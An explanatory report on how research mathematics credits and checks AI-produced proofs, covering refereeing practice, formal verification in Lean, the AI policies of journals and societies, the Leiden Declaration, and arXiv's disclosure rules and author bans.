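# How research mathematics discloses, credits and checks AI contributions

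## How mathematicians credited and checked results before AI

Research mathematicians state and prove new theorems. Their customs for credit and checking developed in small communities of specialists, where a named author vouches for a proof, a colleague reads it for a journal, and others then build on it or find a flaw in it. Since late 2025, a growing share of new proofs has come from large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model learns from an enormous amount of text to continue a passage piece by piece, and its developers train it further to work through long problems. It can write a research-level argument in the same fluent style whether the argument is right or wrong. The results include a proof in November 2026 of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Journals, learned societies and AI companies have had to decide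 whom to credit for such work, what a paper must disclose and what counts as checked, starting from customs that were looser than outsiders tend to assume.

### Proofs and their route into print

A proof is an argument that starts from accepted statements and reaches a new one by steps that each follow from what came before. Hales's *Formal Proof* (2008) gives a short example, the proof that 1 + 1 = 2. With 1 defined as the number after 0 and 2 as the number after 1, the equation follows from applying the definition of addition twice.

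Mathematicians write journal proofs in prose for specialists and deliberately leave out routine steps, because a proof with every step in it would be too long for anyone to take in. What counts as routine depends on the reader, and errors can go unnoticed in the steps left out. Hales points out that even Euclid's first proposition, the construction of an equilateral triangle, assumes without justification that two circles meet.

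An author usually posts a preprint, a version made public before any journal has judged it, on the server arXiv and also sends the paper to a journal. Editors at the top journals first ask senior people for "quick opinions" on whether the result matters. They look for a referee to check whether it is right only if the answer is favourable, as Greiffenhagen describes in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*. More than a year typically passes between preprint and publication. Meanwhile, the author gives talks on the result and other specialists start to use it. If it lasts, it ends up in textbooks, often with a better proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, makes winners wait two years after publication in a refereed journal to allow time for this process.

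### What referees check

The fullest evidence on refereeing comes from Greiffenhagen's *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024), which draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and 8 people at publishers, and on more than 100 referee reports. Most papers have only one referee, because refereeing is so much work that editors hesitate to ask a second person. Interviewees estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though some recalled spending fifty hours or six weeks on one paper.

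Few referees read a paper line by line. Most look closely only at the few places where the difficulty must lie. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, having already thought about the problem and knowing where the trouble had to be. Another had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the second part. Referees seldom find outright mistakes this way. More often they find a gap, a step that the text does not justify well enough to follow, which the author must then fill. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles answered question after question easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw, which Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof. Some disputes between author and referee are never resolved because neither can show the other wrong.

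Referees in mathematics usually know whose paper they are reading, and this affects how closely they check it. A specialist with a long record of sound papers gets less scrutiny than a new PhD, or than the same specialist writing in another field. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it only works if the author has a record to judge by and a reputation to lose. Greiffenhagen's interviewees all held the author mainly responsible for correctness, and one put the author's responsibility at 100 per cent and the referee's at 85.

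Publication makes a result more credible but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. In a survey of 13 editors by Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), only about half expected referees to check every detail. Greiffenhagen's sample leans towards highly ranked journals, so refereeing in general may well be worse than the interviews suggest. Some of the editors thought that minor journals did almost no refereeing. The mathematicians interviewed relied instead on errors being found when results are used. Somebody applies a theorem, gets an impossible answer and traces the fault back, as one professor did when a doctoral student's finished thesis turned out to rest on a published mistake. Until that happens, people cite results they have not checked, which Geist and colleagues classify as knowledge by testimony.

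### Authors, acknowledgements and citations

Mathematicians who sign a paper as authors claim a share in creating the mathematics and take responsibility if it is wrong. The American Mathematical Society's *Ethical Guidelines and AMS Journal Policies* records a tradition of listing authors alphabetically, so the order of names does not show who had the decisive idea.

An acknowledgement thanks someone for help, such as a conversation or a correction, but leaves responsibility for the paper with the authors. For the sciences in general, the Council of Science Editors' *Editor Roles and Responsibilities* reserves acknowledgements for support that falls short of authorship, and asks for the helper's approval before they are named.

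A citation credits an idea or theorem to earlier work. It does not require the earlier author's approval or imply that they helped with the new paper. Mathematicians treat a failure of attribution as a defect in the paper itself. One clause of the European Mathematical Society's *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* covers both false mathematical statements and false attributions. Under it, a journal should publish a correction or a retraction if an author reports either one. The American Mathematical Society likewise makes mathematicians personally responsible for separating their own work from other people's, which they can do only if they know where their ideas came from.

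### Two proofs that defeated their readers

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Francis Guthrie posed the problem in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a solution in 1879, but nobody spotted the error in it for ten years. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem by reducing it to a finite list of map fragments and having a computer work through the cases. Readers could inspect the written part of the argument, but not the code. As Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof*, running the program again gave little reassurance because a second run would repeat any programming mistake. A neater proof of 1995 had the same weakness because it used 633 fragments, 137 of which required about 20 million cases each.

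Georges Gonthier's remedy was a formal proof, which Harrison (2008) defines as a proof in an artificial language that permits only a fixed repertoire of steps, so that a purely mechanical process can check it. Formalization means writing a statement and its proof in such a language, with the help of software called a proof assistant. Doing this by hand is infeasible. Hales cites a calculation that in one classic foundation for mathematics, the number 1 takes more than four trillion symbols to write out in full. Gonthier first formalized a proof that part of the 1995 program was correct, but then had to ask whether his formal definition of "correct" was right. To settle this, he and his collaborators had to formalize the whole theorem, which they finished in 2005.

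Thomas Hales turned to formalization after a frustrating peer review of his proof of the Kepler conjecture. Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid of oranges on a fruit stall, which fills about 74 per cent of space. Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998 with a long text and several large computations. The referees tested many individual claims, found them essentially right and became strongly convinced that the proof was correct, but they could not check every step. The full proof appeared only in 2006, without their complete certification.

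By then Hales had already announced a project to formalize the proof. The official account is *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015). The team corrected hundreds of small errors, and one computation, which establishes nearly a thousand inequalities, took around 5,000 hours of processor time. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the project took about 20 years of human labour and produced some 500,000 lines of code. The referees had been right about the theorem, but they were also justified in withholding certification. The team formalized a version of the 1998 proof reworked to suit the computer, so they do not say that they verified the original, which may still contain errors.

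### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

Gonthier used a proof assistant called Coq, and most of the Kepler work ran in another, HOL Light. The system that most mathematicians now choose is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Here is a complete theorem in it:

```
theorem two_and_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the formal statement, meaning the theorem as written in Lean, and the part after `:=` is the proof. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. Lean computes 2 + 2 and gets 4, which reduces the statement to 4 = 4. If the 4 in the original line were changed to a 5, the statement would still be grammatical, but Lean would reject any proof of it. Gonthier's formalization uses the same method on a larger scale. He proved once that a procedure for checking map fragments is correct, and could then settle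 a fragment with 20 million cases by letting the proof assistant compute.

In a proof assistant, proofs are accepted or rejected by the kernel, a small program that only applies the rules of the logic. HOL Light's kernel is a few hundred lines long and rests on ten rules of inference and three axioms, so it is small enough for experts to review repeatedly. Nobody needs to trust the person or AI that wrote a proof, because the kernel checks every proof by the same rules and rejects any wrong step.

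Few proofs start from nothing. Mathlib, the shared library that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, and human experts review what goes into it. The review matters most for the definitions. A kernel can reject a faulty proof, but it takes a person to notice that a definition or a statement means something other than what mathematicians intend. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, a short piece of code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The theorem is about positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, yet Lean accepts it as a statement without complaint. (Lean code written by AI calls for further tests.)

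Editors also judge whether a result is interesting, which a kernel does not do. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich observes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify 17 + 18 = 35, which is true but uninteresting.

### The longest proof

In mathematics, a group is a system of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the pieces that make up all finite groups, much as primes make up the whole numbers. The theorem that classifies them lists several infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

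Specialists considered the classification of finite simple groups complete around 1980, and group theorists used it to solve nearly every major problem then open in their field. But in a 2004 article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Michael Aschbacher wrote that gaps had kept appearing in the proof for twenty years and that some of the "well-known" results it relied on were not in the literature. Most of the gaps were closed quickly, but one was serious, and Aschbacher and Stephen Smith had only just dealt with it. A separate group had set out in the early 1980s to write down the whole proof in one place. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Solomon reported in 2018 that seven of the twelve planned volumes were in print and hoped to finish by 2023.

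On October 26, 2026, the AI company Axiom released a complete formalization in Lean. Its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The formalization revealed 34 places where the published record needed more than a trivial repair. The worst involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps to show nothing is missing from the list. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem's 1986 proof depends on a false assertion. The theorem is true, and Axiom supplied a new proof.

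This error went unnoticed through forty years of heavy use, which casts doubt on the view that the community catches the errors that matter. Using a theorem only tests whether its statement is true, so applying a true theorem won't reveal a flaw in its proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, provides a citation for the project that names 31 people and no AI system.

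### From October 2025 to December 2026

Over these fourteen months plausible proofs became much easier to produce, but people still needed as long as ever to read them carefully. Formalization became easier too. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced an AI formalization of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions that first ran to about 500,000 lines, as long as the Kepler proof that had taken 20 years of labour. But a specialist still needs a day or two to check a paper that has no formal proof, and such papers began to arrive in large numbers. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) reports that SODA, a leading conference on algorithms, received about 50 per cent more submissions than it expected for its 2027 meeting. William Kretschmer, who sat on the programme committee, handled 42 papers and judged at least 12 of them to be poor work that relied heavily on AI. Half of those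 were easy to dismiss. The others took more effort, and one received good scores from experts who had read its polished first few pages and had not noticed that the later proofs were empty.

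## The Leiden Declaration and the written rules of journals and societies

The surge extends beyond SODA. In *Where will all the papers go?* (2026), David Craven, a professor at Birmingham, counts 4,040 new mathematics papers on arXiv in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, a rise of 56 per cent. Amit Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, reports in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026) that monthly numbers have almost doubled since 2025 in the fields where AI has had most effect, chiefly combinatorics and metric geometry. These figures count all papers, not just AI-written ones, and Harlev does not claim to know how much of the growth is junk and how much comes from people solving real problems faster. A good part of it could be the latter. Craven thinks he could now produce two papers a day on minor but useful problems and still read them closely enough that any remaining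 errors would be subtle.

Other subjects have the same problem. Journals across subjects that use the submission system ScholarOne received 33 per cent more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2026). Mathematics journals were slow even before the rise. *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* (Goldman, 2026) gives the median wait from submission to acceptance as 12.2 months at *Advances in Mathematics* and 17 months at the *Annals of Applied Probability*. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reported that by June 2026 editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet.

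Craven expects the shortage of referees to get worse. Editors look for referees among people who publish in the area, but they will avoid anyone they know is producing AI papers in bulk, so the requests will fall on the remaining experts. Mathematicians also referee other people's papers because they want their own refereed, whereas a company's model can add hundreds of papers to the queue without refereeing any.

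### What authors must disclose

AI rules usually start from a short statement issued in February 2023 by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers. COPE holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. It also cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright, since it is not a legal person. The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts this statement as the Society's policy. The statement was on that page in May 2024, and the Society does not appear to have replaced it since, although it has had an Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community whose remit includes AI in publications.

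The statement is older than models that can prove research-level theorems, and its disclosure rule does not mention getting a proof from a model. Authors must disclose which AI tool they used, and how, if they used it to write the manuscript, make images, or collect and analyse data. The disclosure goes in the "Materials and Methods (or similar section)", which suits a biology paper better than a mathematical one.

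The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2025, goes much further. Clause 2.1.5 bars generative AI from authorship because, as COPE argues, it cannot be accountable. Clause 2.5.1 makes the named authors responsible for the whole paper and requires them to check AI output for errors and plagiarism. They must also cite any work on which the output depends.

Clause 2.5.2 requires authors to declare any use of AI, whether it suggested ideas, did calculations, constructed or verified proofs, or only improved the English. They must name the tool and describe what it did, either at the relevant point in the paper or in the acknowledgements. Ordinary mathematical software needs a declaration only if it did a substantial part of the work. The editor can ask for further details, and the editor and the Society make the final decision on whether the use was acceptable.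 Clause 2.5.3 requires authors to confirm that the tool's terms of use do not claim ownership of their content or limit what they can do with it.

The duty to cite whatever the output depends on is probably the hardest of these to meet. A model can reproduce an idea from a paper the author has never seen and give no reference. The author would then have to suspect that the idea is someone else's before looking for the source.

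The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the subject, has a much shorter rule. Its *Submission Guidelines* require an AI use declaration with every manuscript, even if the author used no AI. If a model contributed an idea or a proof, the author must describe the contribution and say where it appears in the paper. Authors must be human and take full responsibility for the content, including the accuracy of the citations.

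Suppose a mathematician gets a paper's key lemma from a model and then writes the paper without further help. COPE's wording arguably requires no disclosure. A London Mathematical Society journal would expect the author to name the model and describe its contribution. The *Annals* would expect the author to point to the lemma, though its guidelines do not require the model's name. Knowing which lemma came from the model is more useful to a referee than knowing the model's name, because a referee reads only a few parts of a paper closely and would want to read that lemma closely.

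Springer, one of the largest publishers of mathematics journals, plans to make AI statements compulsory for all new submissions by the end of 2026, according to *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026). De Bie heard this as a member of a Springer journal's editorial board. Many authors will have to start adding these statements, since he found none in 85 of the 152 preprints he examined in September 2026.

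SODA had a disclosure mandate for its 2027 meeting, but Kretschmer considers it too vague to have done any good. Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and only a few of the well-meaning ones gave enough detail to be useful. One group of authors admitted in their reply to the referees that they had never read their own submission, which a model had written in full. They wanted to find out whether it would get past human referees, and they intended to train the model on the referees' comments. Rules like COPE's make a human responsible for a paper, but they can't ensure that this person has read it.

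### What referees may do

The London Mathematical Society does not let referees use AI for the review itself. Under clause 3.5, uploading a manuscript in any format to an AI tool is misconduct. A referee who has already written a report may use a model to improve the wording, but may give it only the text of the report and must tell the editor. Clause 4.6 places similar limits on editors, so they can't ask a model to pick out clearly weak submissions.

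The Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) also forbids referees to upload papers to ChatGPT or similar models, which it says compromises the confidentiality of the author's material. BioRender, a software company that tracks publishers' AI policies, recorded this rule in May 2026. The *Annals* submission guidelines contain no rule for referees.

Confidentiality seems a weak reason to ban referees from using AI in mathematics, where the author has usually posted the paper on arXiv before a referee sees it, though it is a stronger reason for the minority of papers that are not yet public. Some referees now think the bans make checking worse. Michael Goldman, a research director at the French national research centre CNRS, trusts an AI audit of a proof more than a human one, including his own. He will no longer spend hours checking papers, least of all for journals that deny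 referees this help. If many others agree, journals with a ban will lose referees or have referees who quietly ignore it, because an editor cannot see how someone produced a report.

### How the Declaration came about

Each of these organisations wrote rules for its own publications, but the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) attempts to state norms for the whole subject. Jim Portegies, the Eindhoven mathematician who convened its working group, traces the idea to a pub during a conference in Cambridge, according to Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*. In September 2025, about 60 people from ten countries, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists, met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden for the conference Mechanization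 and Mathematical Research.

A working group of 16 people from 15 universities spent the next eight months on the 11-page text, with comments from many other mathematicians. One of the 16, Michael Harris of Columbia University, wrote on the blog Silicon Reckoner that the members' relations to AI were "extremely varied" and that they discussed at length how much the document should cover. Scientific American reported that Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden, had never seen so much debate over such a short text.

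The group published the Declaration on June 2, 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it the same day. Sorger (2026) informed the Union's member organisations in a circular, *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, and noted that the Union's Committee on Publishing had followed the drafting closely. According to the Declaration's *News* page, *Nature* endorsed both the process and the conclusions in an editorial later that month. The Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative and a Carnegie Mellon institute for computer-aided reasoning have since endorsed the Declaration too.

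More than 130 people had signed the Leiden Declaration by the time it was published, and more than 1,500 had signed about a week later. By November 24, 2026, there were 4,445 signatories. They confirm their identity with a verified email address or a researcher ID. They need not be mathematicians, and recent signatories include a professor at a medical school.

Support among the learned societies is more mixed than the signatures suggest. Christoph Sorger, the Union's secretary general, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. In August the European Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) acknowledged a wide range of views among mathematicians and within the Society's Executive Committee. The London Mathematical Society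 published a neutral summary when the Declaration came out. Neither society is listed as an endorser.

### What the Declaration recommends

Leiden University (2026) presents the Declaration, which does not call for a ban on AI, as a way to protect the core values of mathematics. The working group says these values include proofs that anyone with the expertise can check without proprietary equipment, and results with specific authors who take both credit and responsibility.

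Its main practical recommendation to individuals is to add a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" to their papers. The section should cover all automated tools, including proof assistants, other mathematical software and language models. This is broader than the London Mathematical Society's rule, which exempts routine software from disclosure. The working group does not specify the section's form or level of detail. "Computational resource" would naturally include the amount of computing behind a result, which would tell readers whether they had the resources to repeat the work, but the recommendation does not state this explicitly.

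Human authors are solely responsible for the correctness of their arguments and the completeness of their citations. Because models often fail to cite the work they draw on, the Declaration recommends that authors deliberately search for the sources of an AI-assisted result and say so in the paper if the search fails. The London Mathematical Society's rule has no such provision for ideas whose source can't be traced. The working group also encourages authors to give formal proofs where feasible, to make the referee's job easier, and to consider whether a small or non-proprietary tool would be enough.

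The Leiden Declaration recommends that mathematical organisations and funders write policies on AI in publishing and hold automated results to standards that fit the risks. Such standards might include a human description of the central argument, formal verification "when appropriate", or an outside review before submission. It also asks organisations to insist that results still appear in peer-reviewed venues, with press releases and blog posts only in support. Portegies gave Scientific American an example of results publicised before peer review. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later. The declaration also recommends that organisations support research laboratories independent of industry, legal help for mathematicians who negotiate with companies,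 and publishing contracts that let authors keep their work out of training data.

The working group asks policymakers for stronger legal protection for authors, tighter regulation of the AI industry and public computing infrastructure. It also advises them to consult experts, including mathematicians, rather than rely on press releases.

The recommendations to companies are the least substantial, and mathematicians have the least power to bring them about. The working group concedes that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. It asks that collaborations between mathematicians and industry meet the standards mathematicians expect of their colleagues, and that they leave employees and contributors free to speak openly about company policy. Ochigame considers the appeal to companies the most crucial part of the document, because companies use mathematicians' work to develop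 AI without the mathematicians' consent.

All the rules in the following table reserve authorship for humans. They differ mainly on what authors should disclose and what referees may do.

| Rule | What authors disclose | Where in the paper | AI use by referees |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Mathematical Society (COPE statement, 2023) | The tool and its use in writing, images or data | Materials and Methods or a similar section | Not in the statement |
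| London Mathematical Society (November 2025) | Any use of AI, with the tool's name and what it did | At the relevant point or in the acknowledgements | Only to polish a finished report |
| Annals of Mathematics (as of November 2026) | A declaration in every paper, plus any idea or proof from AI | Authors give the location of each AI idea or proof | Not in the guidelines |
| Leiden Declaration (June 2026, recommendation only) | All automated tools, including proof assistants | A separate disclosure section | Follow the publisher's rules and be open about any use |

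### Objections to the Declaration

The Declaration's most obvious weakness is that nobody enforces it. A signatory who ignores the recommendations faces no penalty, and the Carnegie Mellon institute that endorsed them described them as "intentionally modest". Publishers do have penalties. For egregious misrepresentation, SIAM can reject the paper, limit the author's future submissions, inform the author's institution or retract a published article. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported that arXiv now bans authors for a year over invented references and other obvious signs of AI text. But a penalty only deters people who expect to be caught, and a careful author can hide AI use fairly easily. SODA's mandate was a condition of submission, and authors still broke it with little consequence. Making the Declaration binding would therefore help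 less than one might hope, at least for disclosure.

Harlev attributes the problem to incentives. Mathematicians get jobs for being first to solve a problem and gain little from writing the solution well, so anyone who takes their time risks being beaten to the result. Harlev used AI to solve a significant open problem in queueing theory, then spent three weeks with an advisor finding the idea that made the already correct proof clear. Partway through, Harlev began to fear that someone else would publish first. The Declaration suggests that its values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results", but a delay is much less risky for a professor with a permanent post than for a student. Harlev instead proposes that each hiring committee and journal announce now what kinds of work it will reward, without waiting for the whole discipline to agree.

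David Bachman, a mathematics professor, objects in *The Leiden Declaration* that better citation will not preserve credit for human work, because mathematicians cite the results they use directly but not the earlier results those depend on. Suppose an AI proof uses a human theorem, and a second AI proof then uses the first. The second paper cites only the first AI proof, so the human theorem gets no credit there. Human authors lost credit this way long before AI, but it will happen much faster if AI proofs come to outnumber human ones, and no recommendation in the Declaration would prevent it. Bachman would accept some loss of credit in exchange for faster progress.

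Bachman also finds that the Declaration says little about proofs that no human can follow. In June 2026 he gave the hypothetical example of a ten-billion-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a machine might find and verify but nobody could read in a lifetime. He slightly overstates the omission, because the working group suggests that organisations could require a human description of the central argument. However, it doesn't say what they should do with a formally verified proof if nobody can write such a description.

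Another criticism concerns the purpose of mathematics. Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay by András Juhász of Oxford, opposes recent statements that put the human process of discovery above public knowledge. Juhász imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but prefer years of experiments because they would understand more. He argues that if mathematical problems matter to the public, keeping AI away from them is equally hard to defend, and if they don't, it is unclear why the public should pay for the research. Juhász doesn't name the Declaration, and he mainly opposes banning AI or reserving problems for humans, neither of which the Declaration proposes. But his argument does count against its advice on delay. That advice is easier to defend when the delay is for finding sources or writing a readable proof, since the public benefits from both.

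The Declaration reserves both credit and responsibility for humans, so anyone who thinks an AI system can be an author has a reason not to sign it at all. COPE's argument supports only the restriction on responsibility. It gives a reason why a model cannot answer for a paper, but that doesn't show that the model had no part in creating the mathematics. Mathematicians have usually claimed both credit and responsibility by putting their names on a paper, which becomes awkward when the main ideas came from a model.

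The recommendation on peer review may be the hardest to carry out. The working group wants AI results to go through journals, which already receive more submissions than they can handle. Craven asks why the output of AI models should go to journals at all, since human mathematicians need publications to get jobs and promotions but OpenAI does not, and a press release serves its purposes better. Goldman would do without journals altogether. He argues that specialists already find new work through arXiv and their colleagues, and that a journal's acceptance mainly gives hiring committees something to count.

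## AI statements on arXiv: what is required and what authors write

arXiv's rules on AI are the first that most mathematics papers have to meet. arXiv does not referee papers. Its moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees, who look at whether a submission is on topic, original and properly presented. They do not check its proofs.

### arXiv's rules

arXiv has had an AI policy since January 2023. Like COPE's statement of the following month, it rules out AI authors. arXiv had the further reason, as infoDOCKET's *AI* (2023) reported, that a program can't agree to its terms and conditions. Everyone who signs a paper is individually responsible for all of it, including any plagiarism, mistakes or false references that came from a model. Authors must also report significant use of AI that generates text, just as they would report an instrument or a piece of software.

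The policy leaves the amount of detail to each subject's standards for describing methods, and arXiv has no separate AI rule for mathematics. This works well enough in experimental physics, where authors describe their methods anyway, but mathematicians don't have that habit. An author who got a lemma from a model has surely made significant use of the model, but the policy doesn't require them to say which lemma it was.

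Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has also limited each author to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time, in every subject. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) presents the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The limit would restrict authors like Craven, who thinks he could write two papers a day with AI. It applies whether or not an author used AI, so authors can't avoid it by failing to disclose AI use.

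### The one-year ban

arXiv's ban on authors who submit unchecked AI output became widely known in May 2026, when Thomas Dietterich, the chair of its computer science section, described it in a thread on X. Aaron Tay, of the Singapore Management University library, noted that Dietterich did not post it on a formal arXiv page. CERN Courier (2026) describes the ban as a way of enforcing existing standards rather than a new rule.

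The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a model wrote. Such evidence would include references to papers that don't exist, a chatbot's remark to its user left in the text, or a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. The Aperiodical quotes Dietterich as saying that after such a lapse "we can't trust anything in the paper". Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* listed much broader grounds for a ban than Dietterich's examples, including any error a model wrote. That list comes from arXiv's clause on authors' responsibility.

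A false proof is not incontrovertible evidence that nobody checked it, because mathematicians overlook errors even in proofs they have read with care. Pure mathematicians also rarely have experimental data to leave out. The ban can apply to a mathematician who cites invented papers, but it probably would not have applied to the SODA submission with a polished opening and empty proofs.

arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. According to The Next Web, the section chair must confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and the author can appeal. arXiv's help page *Appealing a moderation decision* describes how appeals work for papers that moderators have declined or reclassified. The author writes through the support portal and explains why the moderators should reconsider. An appellate moderator then decides, usually within two weeks.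 A denial is final and comes without detailed feedback, although a section chair may look into unusual cases where the procedure went wrong. The page doesn't mention suspensions, so it is unclear whether a banned author would follow the same route.

arXiv usually holds all the co-authors of a paper jointly responsible, provided they agreed to have their names on it. This gives mathematicians a good reason to ask what their collaborators did with a model, since one person's invented reference could lead to a suspension for everyone.

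arXiv's officers have described what happens after the year in two different ways. Dietterich said that a peer-reviewed venue must first accept anything the author wants to post. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, gave CERN Courier a milder version, in which arXiv makes this demand only in some cases and typically drops it after three such papers. Even the milder version is severe for a mathematician. At the pace of mathematics journals, three acceptances could take several years, during which colleagues would see the author's work late.

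None of this forces authors to disclose their use of AI. An author who takes a proof from a model, checks it thoroughly and never mentions the model breaks arXiv's reporting rule but leaves no evidence that could lead to a ban.

### What 152 papers disclosed

Hendrik De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, wanted to know how many mathematicians use AI in their research and how they disclose it. He checked every new paper from September 14 to 18, 2026, including cross-listed papers, in two arXiv categories that he follows for his own work. One was classical analysis and ordinary differential equations, and the other was representation theory, which uses linear algebra to study symmetry. He looked for AI statements, passages in which authors say whether they used AI and for what. Authors usually put these at the end of the introduction, in the acknowledgements or in a separate section.

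| Category | Papers | No statement | No AI used | Only language, typesetting or figures | AI used for the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical analysis | 76 | 42 | 2 | 4 | 28 |
| Representation theory | 76 | 43 | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| Both | 152 | 85 (55.9%) | 6 (3.9%) | 8 (5.3%) | 53 (34.9%) |

In both fields, most authors who wrote a statement reported mathematical use of AI, and hardly anyone wrote one to say that they had not used AI. Many of the 85 papers without a statement may therefore come from people who thought they had nothing to declare. De Bie suspects that others used AI and didn't say so, which would make 35 per cent an underestimate, but his count can't show by how much. Even if every statement is accurate, the share of papers with mathematical AI use could be anywhere from 35 per cent, if none of those 85 papers involved it, to 91 per cent, if all of them did.

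De Bie calls the AI use in the 53 papers intensive, but his category includes any mathematical use, which could range from a search for errors to a proof of the main result. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026), a broader study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the share of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August. Only 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

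In De Bie's sample, 40 per cent of papers acknowledged some AI use. The gap between 25 and 40 per cent could reflect another month's growth, the choice of fields or a different way of reading the statements. De Bie's sample also covered a week just after news about AI and the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. That news may have led some authors to mention AI when they otherwise would not have.

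De Bie then wrote individually to all 152 papers' authors, about 300 people. He asked those without a statement to add one, even if they had used no AI. He thanked the others and suggested improvements where he saw room. He had planned to do this for two weeks but stopped after one because it took so long. He could have automated the work with a model, but he enjoyed the contact with people and wrote every email himself.

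By mid-October he had 33 replies, some evidently written by a model. Several authors promised to add an AI statement when they revised their papers, and an arXiv editor promised to look further into AI statements. One author said that AI had found a link they had never noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. Another compared AI's effect to what happened in the early twentieth century to the Italian school of algebraic geometry, a brilliant group whose later work became notorious for unreliable proofs.

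The replies are weak evidence about the people who didn't answer, who probably include those with the most reason to avoid the subject. De Bie also has no comparison group, because he wrote to everyone, so if many of the 85 papers gain a statement in their next version, it will be hard to tell whether his emails were the cause.

### Why authors stay silent

Some mathematicians use AI daily and recommend it to colleagues but hesitate to mention it in their papers. *The Disclosure Tax*, an essay by the mathematician Brett Wick (Washington University in St. Louis), attributes this to incentives. Authors worry more that readers will think they didn't come up with the proof than that a referee will think it is wrong. Nobody rewards a paper for disclosing AI use, but a sceptical referee may hold the disclosure against it, and a reader may take "AI-assisted" to mean "AI-generated". An author who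 considers only these incentives will not disclose AI use unless a journal requires it.

The "tax" in Wick's title is the disadvantage faced by authors who disclose AI use before most others do. If everyone disclosed, an AI statement would be as unremarkable as a software citation and would not disadvantage anyone. Until then, each author would rather someone else went first. Wick fears that the eventual norm will come from a scandal in which someone is found to have concealed their use of AI.

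Some of the reluctance to disclose AI use is more principled. Mathematicians don't report which colleague they talked to over coffee, and they rarely name the software that checked a routine calculation. A reader can check a proof without knowing where it came from. Wick takes this argument seriously but distinguishes a calculation, which anyone can rerun, from help in shaping an argument. A model that gives such help is more like a colleague who suggests ideas, and mathematicians have long-standing, strong norms about crediting colleagues. Another problem with the argument is that referees check selectively, and where a proof came from affects how closely they read it.

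Wick describes a field in which almost nobody admits to using AI, but counts by Abrishami and De Bie suggest that this is no longer true, at least on arXiv. If Wick is right about the incentives, the penalty for admitting AI use should already be falling. But acknowledgements may have increased only because more people use AI, and authors could be as reluctant to disclose it as before.

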